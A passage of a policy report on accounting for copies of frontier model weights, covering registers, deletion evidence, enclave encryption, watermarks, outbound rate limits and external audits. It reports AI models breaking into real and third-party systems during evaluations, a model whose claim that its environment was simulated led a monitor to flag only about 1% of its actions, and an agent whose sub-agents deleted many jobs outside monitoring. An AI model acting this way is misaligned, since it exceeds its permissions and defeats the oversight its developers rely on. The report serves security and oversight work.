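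In most real searches, the bigger worry is that the estimate will be too low, because a copy that is hard to find in one search tends to be hard to find in the others. A low estimate is therefore only a weak reason to stop looking, though a high one is still a good reason to continue. The method does not help if someone deliberately keeps a copy out of every place being searched.

### Casar's question to Anthropic

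Anthropic has faced a similar question in public, about whether it had found every incident rather than every copy. Its July 2026 review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. In a letter of 10 August, published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026), 22 members of Congress asked whether Anthropic had now identified every unauthorised action by these models. If not, they asked what prevented "a complete accounting", and on what basis Anthropic could assure them that no comparable incident remained undiscovered.

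Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar called the reply insufficient. He asked again which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones.

In an assessment published by 10 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for relevant transcripts in July, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. The company found those runs in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. The fourth incident had therefore gone unnoticed for about seven months, compared with about three months for the earliest previously known incident.

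In July, Anthropic described the 141,006 as runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access". It thus missed some runs because it chose what to review based on which environments it believed were connected, even though a mistaken belief about which environments were connected had led to the incidents. It found the missing runs only when it built another list for another purpose.

Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many. They included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, as well as transcripts from training environments and "many" non-cyber evaluations. Anthropic first searched them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

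Finding all four incidents again is a useful but small test of the scan. A scan that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The four were also similar, as all of them happened in environments built by the same partner and involved unintended internet access. Anthropic already knew about them when it designed the scan. The first pass set aside 98% of the transcripts. If an agent had copied weights from one internal cluster to another, the transcript might have contained no public address, so this scan could have missed it.

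The assessment also shows how searches can fail together when they rely on a model's own account of its actions. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors on the run in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider scan did find this incident.

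So Anthropic clearly told Casar whether there were only three incidents, but only partly explained what the original runs covered. It described how it had chosen the runs but did not specify the months or models. Casar also complained that Anthropic had not said how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. That frequency matters for a register too, because an agent outside its container could leave copies where nobody would think to look.

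METR has agreed to investigate the incidents, with access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents happened. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and can be extended. The Indian Express reports that this investigation is separate from METR's November report on Anthropic's research.

Anthropic's second account is more useful than its first because it explains what the company searched, how it searched and what it had missed before. M's developer could describe a search for copies in the same way:

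> On 1 June we searched all storage on our own clusters and compared the results with training-job records and with lists from both cloud hosts. We found 980 copies of Model M, 14 of which were not on our register. We did not search laptops or offline backups.

An official who reads this knows to ask about laptops and backups, but would not know what to follow up on if it said only "We have accounted for all copies."

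### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors also separate the two questions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. It checks that a country's declarations are correct, meaning that what the country declared is accurate, and that they are complete, meaning that it left nothing out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, starts from this distinction.

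Nuclear material makes part of this easier because inspectors can measure it. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships 30, it should have 90 left. If inspectors measure only 88, the plant has to explain the other 2. The difference might be a measurement error, but inspectors know that something may be missing before they know where it went. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA commonly responds to some ambiguous findings by taking a new physical inventory of the facility, which is slow and expensive.

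This doesn't work for weights because copying M leaves the original unchanged, so the developer still has all 2 terabytes. The only changes are elsewhere, such as a record of the transfer or less free space on the disk that received the copy. Quantity also matters much less than it does for plutonium, where a few hidden grams aren't enough for a bomb. One hidden copy of M is enough to run the model and make a thousand more at almost no cost.

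Baker and colleagues propose tracking the use of AI chips instead. In their comparison, chips are fairly specialised and take up a lot of physical space, while data and algorithms take up little. They don't list weights, but weights are also files on a disk. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise begins with verifying the location of computing hardware, and has an appendix headed "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers".

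The checks that Baker and colleagues describe include one for undeclared work in known data centres and one for undeclared data centres. Similarly, a search for copies needs to cover both unregistered files on known machines and machines missing from the developer's records. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will hide wherever the checks are least likely to catch them. Excellent scans of the main cluster would therefore offer little protection against someone who could keep a copy on an unlisted server.

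Tracking chips restores a check similar to looking for missing mass. An inspector can estimate how much computing a data centre did, for example from its power use, and subtract the computing used by the jobs its owner declared. A large remainder suggests hidden training or use of a model.

The method is too coarse to detect most of the copies on M's list, though. M took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, so a 1% error in the estimate would be 3 × 10^24 operations, enough to hide 30 fine-tuning runs of 10^23 operations each. Any of those runs might produce a variant without refusals. Copying a checkpoint requires no AI chips, so the method could not detect a stray backup. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, and acknowledge that small deployments could fall within the margin of error when inspectors rely on sensors such as power meters.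 Their approach could still help detect a secret training run on M's scale.

The other checks Baker and colleagues propose rely on people, including whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. They doubt that these would reliably expose small-scale use of a frontier model, because a few people can run one, and they may be loyal. But Baker and colleagues are concerned with governments determined to cheat. Most stray copies at a developer probably exist because somebody forgot about them, and the people who forgot have little reason to lie if the developer promises not to punish them. Asking staff should therefore work better for a register than for an arms-control treaty.

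Baker and colleagues also suggest responding to ambiguous evidence first with a request for clarification, then with a focused investigation, and then with more intrusive checks. Similarly, M's auditor could ask a folder's owner about an unexplained file and, if the answer is unsatisfactory, scan everything else the owner's team stores. Teams that expect this also have a reason to keep their records in order.

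### Evidence that a copy is gone

A register can become incomplete when someone removes the entry for a copy that still exists. Under the EU's *Code of Practice*, secure deletion also ends a signatory's duty to protect a model. The developer therefore needs evidence before it treats a copy as gone, and each kind of evidence has limits.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
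| Signed certificate | A named person takes responsibility for deleting particular files | Copies the signer didn't know about, and whether the statement is true |
| Wiped key | Files encrypted only with that key are unreadable, wherever they are | Decrypted copies, and other copies of the key |
| Inspection of a disk | The inspector found no copy on that disk that day | Every other disk |
| Disk overwritten in full | That disk no longer holds the weights | Copies that someone moved beforehand |

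A deletion certificate is most useful when it gives each file's hash, the devices that held the file, the method and time of deletion, and what happened to the backups. The statement "We have deleted Model M" could refer to one folder. These details also make the signer easier to hold responsible if a copy turns up later. For a copy at a government site, a certificate may be the only evidence the developer can get.

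If every stored copy of M's helpful-only variant is encrypted with one key that exists only in a security chip, destroying the key makes all of them useless, including old backups and copies that nobody remembers. The chip may also be able to produce a signed record that it destroyed the key. But the record can't prove that nobody exported the key earlier, or that no researcher saved a decrypted copy to a scratch disk. The developer also has to prepare for this in advance, because if M's released model uses the same key, destroying the key means losing that model too.

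An inspector who looks only for visible files can miss a copy of the weights, because ordinary deletion often removes only the entry that tells the computer where a file is. The data stays on the disk until something else overwrites it. Searching the disk with file-recovery software is a better test. A stronger test is to fill the whole disk with random data and read it all back, which leaves no room for the weights if the inspector knows the disk's true capacity. Physically destroying the disk also eliminates any copy on it, provided that it is the right disk.

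All of this evidence concerns particular files, keys or disks, so it can't prove that no other copies exist. Proving that would require searching every device that could ever have received a copy, including devices the developer doesn't know about. The developer can't tell from the remaining files whether they were copied, because copying leaves them unchanged. At most, the developer can show that it deleted every copy it knew of and that thorough searches have found no others.

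The developer should mark an entry as deleted instead of removing it, and should keep the file's hash and the evidence of deletion. If a scan two years later finds a file with that hash, the developer will know that the deletion failed, who wrongly certified it, and which other deletions by the same person or method to check again.

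## Tying controls to each copy with encryption and hardware

Any search can miss a copy, so it helps if a missed copy is useless to whoever finds it. A developer can store weights only in encrypted form and release the key only to hardware that proves it is running approved software. The hardware then decrypts the weights in protected memory. Without the key, a cloud host, a thief or someone who finds a forgotten backup cannot read the stored file.

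The proof is an attestation, a signed statement from a chip about which software it is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes the design in detail. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, supplied the test environments in Anthropic's July 2026 incidents.

### One load of Model M

Suppose the developer of Model M wants a cloud host to serve the 4-bit copy without the host's staff being able to read it.

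1. The developer writes a loader, the program that will decrypt and run M. The loader contains no secrets, so an auditor can read its source code. If the same source always produces exactly the same program, the auditor can also build it and learn which hash the chip should report.
2. The developer encrypts M with a data key, encrypts that key with a second key held by a key service, and uploads both results to the host. The auditor can record the encrypted file's hash but can't tell whether the file contains M.
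3. The host starts the loader in an enclave. The processor hashes the loader and shuts the host's operating system out of its memory. An outsider can't check any of this yet.
4. The loader creates a fresh public key, and the chip signs an attestation that contains this key and the loader's hash. Anyone who receives the attestation can check the signature and compare the hash with the one from step 1.
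5. The key service makes the same checks, then sends the data key in a form that only this enclave can open. An auditor who can read the service's log and rules can confirm this. Other outsiders have to take the developer's word for it.
6. The loader decrypts M and re-encrypts it for the trip to the AI chips, which decrypt it in their own memory. These chips sign attestations too, so the auditor can check that their protection is on.
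7. When the host shuts the enclave down, the decrypted copy disappears. An outsider can't observe this, but the next load needs the key again and leaves another log entry.

The ordinary processor needs an enclave because it handles the decrypted weights on their way to the AI chips, as Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) explains for Nvidia's H100.

The attestation in step 4 identifies the loader but not the model. One loader can run many models, so its hash doesn't show whether the host loaded M's released version or the helpful-only variant. Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* reports this gap in a live service, where the attestation covered neither the model weights nor the software that served them, and didn't show whether someone had added a key for remote administration. M's developer could identify the model by having the loader hash the decrypted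 weights and report the result in a signed statement.

### Who can release the key

The design moves much of the risk from the file to the key service. The host's own key service is the most convenient choice and usually supports enclaves already. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that someone who takes over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, edit the rule for releasing the key and decrypt them. The host could technically do the same. A developer can avoid depending on the host by running the key service on its own machine, but it then has to build the service securely and check attestations correctly. The strictest option is to keep the key service inside the enclave. RAND's SL4 and SL5 effectively require this, although some current enclaves lack the permanent storage that would make it easy.

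An official who hears that M is "encrypted at the host" should therefore ask who can change the release rule and whether a change needs a second person's approval.

Loader approvals also have to expire. If the developer finds a flaw in an old loader but the key service still accepts its hash, an attacker can run the old loader, pass attestation and exploit the flaw to get the weights.

The developer can also compare the register of copies with the key service's log. Every load of an encrypted copy needs a key, so the log includes loads by hosts that nobody at the developer individually approved.

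### What developers have put into use

There is little public evidence that frontier developers protect their main products this way. When Anthropic announced the 2025 design, it said it was "researching and building" the technology and gave weight security as one of two reasons. Its February 2026 list of notable weight controls mentions neither enclaves nor encryption of stored weights, and neither does the April list in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026). Anthropic may use both, since the lists cover only notable controls, but an official can't cite the lists as evidence that it does.

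Cohere, a smaller developer, offers Model Vault Encrypted. According to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, it runs models in enclaves that the cloud operator can't read. The public trials closest to frontier scale used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model, and GLM-5.1, which was already public. A LessWrong post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, estimates about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch enclave-based services by mid-2027.

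In May 2026 the European standards body ETSI published *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform*. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that the document covers encryption of stored models, confidential computing, and verifiable records of how a model was trained. Such records could help a developer fill in the lineage field of its register.

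For models that need SL4 or SL5, RAND strongly recommends enclaves that resist physical attack, keep the encryption key inside and run only audited, signed code, but current chips fall short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the ordinary processor's enclave to isolate memory and check code. They also report that current products have no mechanism to prevent "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually authorised operations into a sequence that leaks data. Because new hardware features take years to develop, they urge developers to approach chipmakers while the chips are still being designed.

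### What the protection costs

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how fast a machine with eight Nvidia B200 chips served models with confidential computing on and off. Turning it on slowed well-tuned software by 1% to 3% and standard set-ups by 30% to 40%. If 400 groups of chips serve M, making up for a 3% loss would take about a dozen extra groups, while a 35% loss would take about 215. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low figure, but they describe their set-up in enough detail for others to repeat the test.

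Much of the difference comes from how the software sends work to the chip. With protection on, each instruction to start a calculation took about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5. In a synthetic test with about 181 instructions per step, protection made each step 2.4 times slower when the instructions were sent one by one, but only 4% slower when they were recorded once and replayed as a unit.

Training on the eight chips was 10% to 13% slower, which would add roughly 10 to 13 days to M's 90-day run. Older results were much worse. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on four protected chips took 8.7 times as long on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, because the chips exchange gradients in many small messages and each one must be encrypted and checked. Grouping the messages reduced GPT-2-XL's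 slowdown to about threefold.

The newer training figure is encouraging, but it covers only chips in one machine, and training M would take thousands of chips. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between machines, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

### Checkpoints and research clusters

| Copies of Model M | Difficulty | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Serving copies | Low | Servers run the same approved program all day |
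| Archives and backups | Low | Nobody runs them, so the key can stay offline |
| Release candidates and variants under test | Medium | Test software changes, but few people need it |
| Training checkpoints | High | Many changing programs need to read them |
| Research copies | High | Researchers write new code and need to see inside the model |

The difficulty with checkpoints is keeping approvals current for the software that reads them. Resumed runs, evaluations and fine-tuning jobs all have to read the checkpoint, and engineers keep changing the software for them. Each change produces a new hash, which someone has to approve before the key service will accept it. The encryption itself is fast. Asad and Grunseid give a top speed of about 13.9 gigabytes per second for one processor core, so a single core could encrypt M's 14-terabyte checkpoint in about 17 minutes, and a training cluster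 has thousands of cores.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave training out of their design, and warn that insecure backups of the weights can defeat it. For the most dangerous models, they outline two remedies. The developer can train on hardened ordinary machines and destroy the unencrypted weights once it has an encrypted copy, or it can train inside enclaves from the start. The first remedy leaves the weights exposed throughout training. If the developer never destroys the unencrypted weights, encrypting the serving copies achieves much less, because a thief can steal the weights from the training cluster instead.

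Research clusters are harder still. Thiergart and colleagues would ban interactive coding wherever software can reach the weights, and would require all code to be tested and signed before it runs. This would slow interpretability work considerably. Nvidia's protected mode also disables detailed performance profiling and precise timing because both could leak secrets. Code that can't use the recorded instructions also runs more slowly, as in the GLM-5.1 trial.

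Researchers also switch between models more often than production servers do. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites an earlier study in which swapping models took longer with protection on. A remote execution service would avoid some of these problems because its operators could approve one program that runs many limited experiments. Thiergart and colleagues still consider it an open question whether hardware can check the software used for training, fine-tuning and interpretability.

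### Signatures and marked copies

A developer can sign M by computing the file's hash and encoding it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is exactly what the developer signed. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes both signing and encrypting the weights before publication. The signature lets a loader reject a file that someone has tampered with or swapped.

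If a leaked file matches the signature, the developer can hardly deny producing it. But if both cloud hosts received the same file, the signature can't show which one leaked it. A thief can also delete the signature or change one weight so that the file no longer matches. The model still runs just as well, because the thief's software doesn't need to check signatures.

To trace a leak, the developer has to give each recipient a slightly different copy. Suppose it picks 1,000 of M's weights and moves each slightly up or down, following a different secret pattern for each host. After a leak, it subtracts the original weights from the leaked ones and compares the changes with each pattern. An unrelated pattern would usually match between about 470 and 530 of the changes by chance. If the first host's pattern matches 900, the leaked file almost certainly came from that host's copy, even though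 someone has altered some of the marked weights.

The marks have to survive compression, so for a 4-bit copy the developer should add them after rounding. Each marked copy has its own hash and needs its own entry in the register. Two recipients who compare their files can find the differences and average out some of the marks. A student model distilled from M's answers wouldn't carry the marks, because they are in M's weights.

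A matching mark identifies which copy leaked, but it can't show whether the host's administrator stole the file or an outsider broke in. Marks also can't trace a leak from the developer's original, which is unmarked. They may discourage a recipient who expects to be caught, but they don't stop anyone from copying or running the model.

### Outbound transfer limits

Limits on outbound data rates slow down a thief who has already reached the weights. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) per second, transferring M's 2 terabytes out would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days.

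| File | Size | Time at 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full checkpoint | 14 TB | 130 days |
| Weights at 16 bits | 2 TB | 18.5 days |
| Weights at 4 bits | 0.5 TB | 4.6 days |
| Distilled student | 50 GB | 11 hours |
| Adapter | 4 GB | 53 minutes |

Copying out the full model would take about 18 days, which gives a security team a good chance of noticing, but a thief could copy out a student model overnight. A thief who can run software next to the full model could also compress it first and finish in 4.6 days. To make copying the student model take 18.5 days, the developer would have to cut the transfer limit to 0.25 megabits per second.

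A limit of 0.25 megabits per second would interfere with ordinary use. If each user receives 50 tokens a second at about four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second is enough for 6,250 simultaneous users, but 0.25 megabits is enough for only about 156. A public service with a million simultaneous users needs 1,600 megabits per second, and at that rate 2 terabytes could leave in under three hours. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit works only if the model is much larger than the outputs it has to send, and that other controls are needed where it isn't.

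Separate network limits for each group of chips help slow theft. A group that serves 500 users needs only 0.8 megabits per second, and at that rate the 4-bit copy would take 58 days to transfer out. However, a thief who controlled 50 groups could take a different fiftieth of the file from each and have all of it in about 28 hours, so the developer also has to monitor the total traffic leaving all groups. A network limit also doesn't stop people from carrying disks out of the building, and Thiergart and colleagues would allow encrypted disks to leave this way for transfers above the limit.

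Anthropic says in both its February and April documents that it uses outbound limits, but it gives no figures, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Claude. If it doesn't want to publish the rate, it could publish the minimum time needed to send out the smallest file with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### What attestation cannot show

Attestation is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. Researchers have published ways to extract secrets from enclaves, such as exploiting flaws in processors and firmware or attaching devices to the wiring between a processor and its memory. Chipmakers usually respond to the flaws with updates where they can, and to the physical attacks by pointing out that their products don't promise to stop them. Cohere's *Security Model* likewise excludes attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware.

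The excluded attacks include the one Habryka feared from a cloud executive. Enclaves still help against a technician who steals a disk or an administrator who copies a file.

An attacker who extracts the signing key from one chip could forge attestations, and the key service might then send M's key to an unprotected machine. The developer can reduce this risk by accepting only known chips in known buildings and refusing any with outdated firmware. But a thief can still keep a stolen encrypted file until someone finds a way to decrypt it, so the developer should report the theft of even an encrypted copy.

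Even with perfect hardware, an attestation shows only that a particular chip ran particular software at a particular time. If all 400 groups of chips that serve M produce valid attestations, an unencrypted checkpoint on a researcher's disk is still just as easy to steal, because it can be read without a key and produces no attestation. Finding that copy still requires the searches that test whether a register is complete.

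The key service's log would come much closer to a full account of M if the weights had never existed unencrypted outside an enclave. Anyone who wanted to run M would then have to get a key from the service or break the protection. To make that claim, the developer would need evidence covering every checkpoint since training began and every program that could read one.

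## What outside reviewers can establish today

An official can't personally examine every checkpoint and every program that reads one, so someone independent has to do it and report back. Several kinds of reviewer already examine frontier developers, but most of their published work is about how models behave, and very little is about where the weights are.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

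METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's argument that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to lead to catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the full report, including five passages missing from the public version. METR also received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic had removed four of the passages to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that publishing any of the five would do Anthropic some harm while telling the public little about the risk, though some information from one passage could have been public. METR would have labelled the public safety redaction "public safety and operational security". That label would fit a detail about security controls, and Anthropic's report has an appendix on weight security, but METR doesn't identify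 the passage.

METR said little about the weights themselves. Anthropic had argued that its controls protect weights from some insiders, and that without further safeguards, Opus 4.6 wouldn't get more permissions than one employee has. METR mostly agreed, but thought the model would probably have many more places to look for security flaws than any one employee. It also accepted Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was unlikely to copy itself out of the company and cause a catastrophe.

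METR describes no test of the access controls, such as requesting weights without a colleague's approval or trying to save them to forbidden storage. It accepted Anthropic's description of the controls and assessed the argument that relied on them. That is reasonable in a review of sabotage, but it isn't evidence that two-party approval works. METR was also judging what models might do while in use, so it had no reason to count stored checkpoints, backups or copies at cloud hosts.

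METR's second review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), covers only one of the four kinds of risk in Anthropic's February 2026 report. METR explicitly left out the two sections on chemical and biological weapons, one of which covers weight security. Someone who hears that METR reviewed the February report could easily and wrongly assume that it reviewed the weight controls too.

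Still, the reviews show that an outsider with access to the underlying records can find mistakes in a developer's claims. Anthropic had written that none of 16 surveyed employees believed Opus 4.6 met its threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. In its original review, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. A developer searching for copies could make the same mistake by recording that a cloud host held none when the host hadn't replied.

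Anthropic also told METR privately that an automated scan had failed to run on 4% of its training environments, and that staff had done a basic check of those by hand. A reviewer of a register should likewise ask which disks a storage scan failed to read and whether anyone checked them by hand, since the scan may report no weights on a disk it couldn't read.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about automated research partly because of outside evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use. Without that evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. People who use a model can see how it behaves but not how many copies of its weights are on the developer's disks, so a reviewer of weight-access claims depends much more on access to the developer's own records.

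A non-disclosure agreement allowed Anthropic to veto publication of either review. But Anthropic let METR say throughout that the work was under way, so people would have noticed if a review had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a review.

Reviews also go out of date. METR worked on the second review from 6 March to 27 April and published it on 8 May. That review didn't apply to Mythos Preview, which some companies were already using. A review of Model M's copies would go out of date even faster, because researchers may make new copies every day.

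### What a security certificate covers

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines an organisation's controls. A Type II report, unlike METR's Type I, also covers how well the controls worked over a period, often several months. An ISO 27001 certificate means that a certification body has checked an organisation's information security management against an international standard.

In both SOC 2 and ISO 27001 reviews, the company under examination proposes what the review will cover. For SOC 2, management describes the system, and the auditor tests controls within that description. For ISO 27001, the company writes a scope statement, and a short version usually appears on the certificate. The company also lists the controls it uses and explains why it leaves others out.

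Suppose the scope statement of M's developer reads:

> Operation and support of the Model M API and chat application.

The auditor picks 25 requests for access to production servers, finds that a colleague of the requester approved each one, and gives the developer a clean result. But 300 people can read late checkpoints and the helpful-only variant on the research cluster, which the auditor never examines because it isn't needed to operate the API. The developer may also have "carved out" its cloud hosts from the SOC 2 report, leaving the hosts' controls to their own auditors.

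Anthropic writes that it has "attempted to broadly align" its weight-security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI. A company can align a programme with a standard without passing an audit, and Anthropic doesn't specify in that sentence which clusters any audit covered. An official should ask for the full scope statement, the system description and the list of carve-outs. If the training and research clusters are in scope, a certificate is useful evidence that someone examined controls there, but it doesn't show that the register of copies is complete unless the auditor tested that separately.

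Even within one cluster, a control may cover some people and not others. ai.rud.is recounts an incident from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, in which an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic's automated monitoring did not cover that employee's AI use or the other agents that the first agent started. One of those other agents deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic found out. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. A reviewer who had checked only whether Anthropic monitors its agents would have missed this gap.

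### Official routes

The European Commission can already demand information from developers, including the register. American proposals rely more on private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. California's legislature has considered a registry of AI auditors (AB 1405) and certification by private bodies (SB 813). The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also includes an external auditor.

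A registry could help an official find a qualified auditor, but it wouldn't determine what the auditor examines. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta don't address secret weights that other organisations hold, so a developer could pass an annual audit against its own framework without anyone counting those copies. To cover them, any of these routes would need an explicit duty to examine weight storage, including research systems and outside hosts.

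Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can also demand an outside review of the risk reports. The Next Web reported in August that the trust had not asked for one.

| Reviewer | What it may see | What it has checked about weights | Variants and outside copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, sabotage review | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | Anthropic's reasoning, with no described test of controls | No count of either |
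| METR, automated research review | Survey details and some internal monitoring results | Nothing, because weight security was outside the section | No |
| SOC 2 or ISO 27001 auditor | Systems within the agreed scope | Access controls on those systems, if they store weights | Only if the scope includes them |
| European AI Office | Information it requests, which could include the register | Developers' answers about preventing theft, still confidential | It could ask about both |
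| Embedded evaluators | Internal systems the developer opens to them | So far mainly the monitoring of AI agents | Depends on the agreement |

### How much assurance a claim needs

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on information from the company and mostly report on a particular system. AAL-1 is the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At AAL-2, the paper's near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more non-public information and examine the organisation as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

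The levels apply to audits in general, so matching them to claims about weights takes some judgement:

| Claim about Model M | What the auditor would do | Likely level |
|---|---|---|
| The copies on our register have these controls | Check a sample from the developer's register | AAL-1 |
| We searched these systems and found these copies | Get lists directly from schedulers and hosts, repeat part of the search, interview staff | AAL-2 |
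| No other copy exists anywhere | Rule out a copy that the developer is deliberately hiding | AAL-4, if at all |

The last claim is so demanding because a dishonest developer can prepare for an audit. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in a conversation for Lawfare, discuss this as the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. M's developer could move its stray copies to an unlisted account the week before the auditor arrives. Most developers probably wouldn't, but an audit that depends on the developer's honesty can't support a claim about every copy.

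An official should therefore ask for the second claim. It is specific enough for an auditor to check with existing methods, and the audit would find the copies that people have forgotten.

### A request a reviewer could send

A reviewer could ask M's developer for six things. The last column is a judgement about what the developer could also publish.

| Item | What to ask | Could the answer be public? |
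|---|---|---|
| Scope rule | Which files count as Model M? Are checkpoints, adapters and distilled students included? | Yes, in full |
| Counts by kind | How many copies are there of each kind, and how many lack refusals or have added dangerous skills? | Yes, if rounded |
| Exceptions | Which copies lack a control that the developer claims, and when will that end? | The number, but no details |
| Outside holders | Who else stores or can decrypt a copy, and which version? | The types of holder, and names that are already public |
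| Reconciliation | Which searches did the developer compare with the register, on what date, and what could they not read? | The method and date, with gaps in general terms |
| Statement on completeness | Which named person will sign, and what does the statement leave out? | Yes |

The scope rule comes first because every number depends on it. A developer that leaves out adapters can report a count that is correct under its own rule but far too low. Members of Congress ran into a similar problem with Anthropic's count of security incidents. In a follow-up letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026), they asked what the number covered and which internal systems a compromised model could reach. A reviewer might also ask whether any of those systems store weights.

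Developers should take care when disclosing small counts. Suppose 9 of M's 980 known copies are helpful-only, and one of the 9 is at an outside evaluator. The developer should give the reviewer all of these details but could tell the public only that "fewer than 20 copies lack refusals". This shows that the developer keeps track of those copies, without helping a thief find them.

The signed statement might read:

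> On 1 June we searched the systems in Annex A and asked every organisation in Annex B for its own list. Annex C names the places we did not search and the organisations that did not reply. The register includes every copy we found, and we know of no others. We will report any further copy to the reviewer within ten days of finding it.

The statement would be false if the security executive who signs it knew about an unlisted checkpoint, but the executive doesn't have to guarantee that no other copy exists, which nobody could honestly do. The statement also reports failed searches and missing replies separately from actual counts of zero. The developer could publish it without the annexes.

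### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons to keep much of this secret. A full register would show a thief where the copies are, and a list of exceptions would show which are easiest to steal. Some details would also help competitors. If M's developer published that it had saved 540 pretraining checkpoints, one every four hours, a rival could work out that the run took 90 days. A count of research variants by subject might show what the company planned to build next.

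ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's August list of ten weight controls has redacted caveats on six of them, without identifying which six. A public reader therefore can't tell whether two-party approval has an important exception. Anthropic also left some weaknesses in its monitoring of AI agents out of the public report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. This is a sensible precaution, since a future model could otherwise learn from the report how to avoid being monitored.

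These arguments count against publishing the details, but much less against showing them to a reviewer. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and hackers hired to test their defences. It suggests showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. The board and sometimes a regulator could then get the full report, while the public gets a summary.

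To check a register, two reviewers could read the full list on a computer in the developer's office and leave with only the agreed counts and their conclusions. This would also protect the reviewers, who are targets themselves, as METR learned in 2026. A government site that the developer is not allowed to disclose is harder to check. If the reviewers lack the necessary clearance, a cleared official would have to check that entry, and the public summary should mention that some copies were outside the review.

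Secrecy leaves the public dependent on the reviewer's judgement. METR's support for Anthropic's five redactions gives the public some reason to accept them, because METR had read the passages and was willing to criticise other parts of the report. METR went further in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies, by stating that, except where noted, no additional redacted information had been important to its conclusions. A reviewer of weight security could make a similar statement, list what the developer refused to show, and say whether the developer could have blocked publication.
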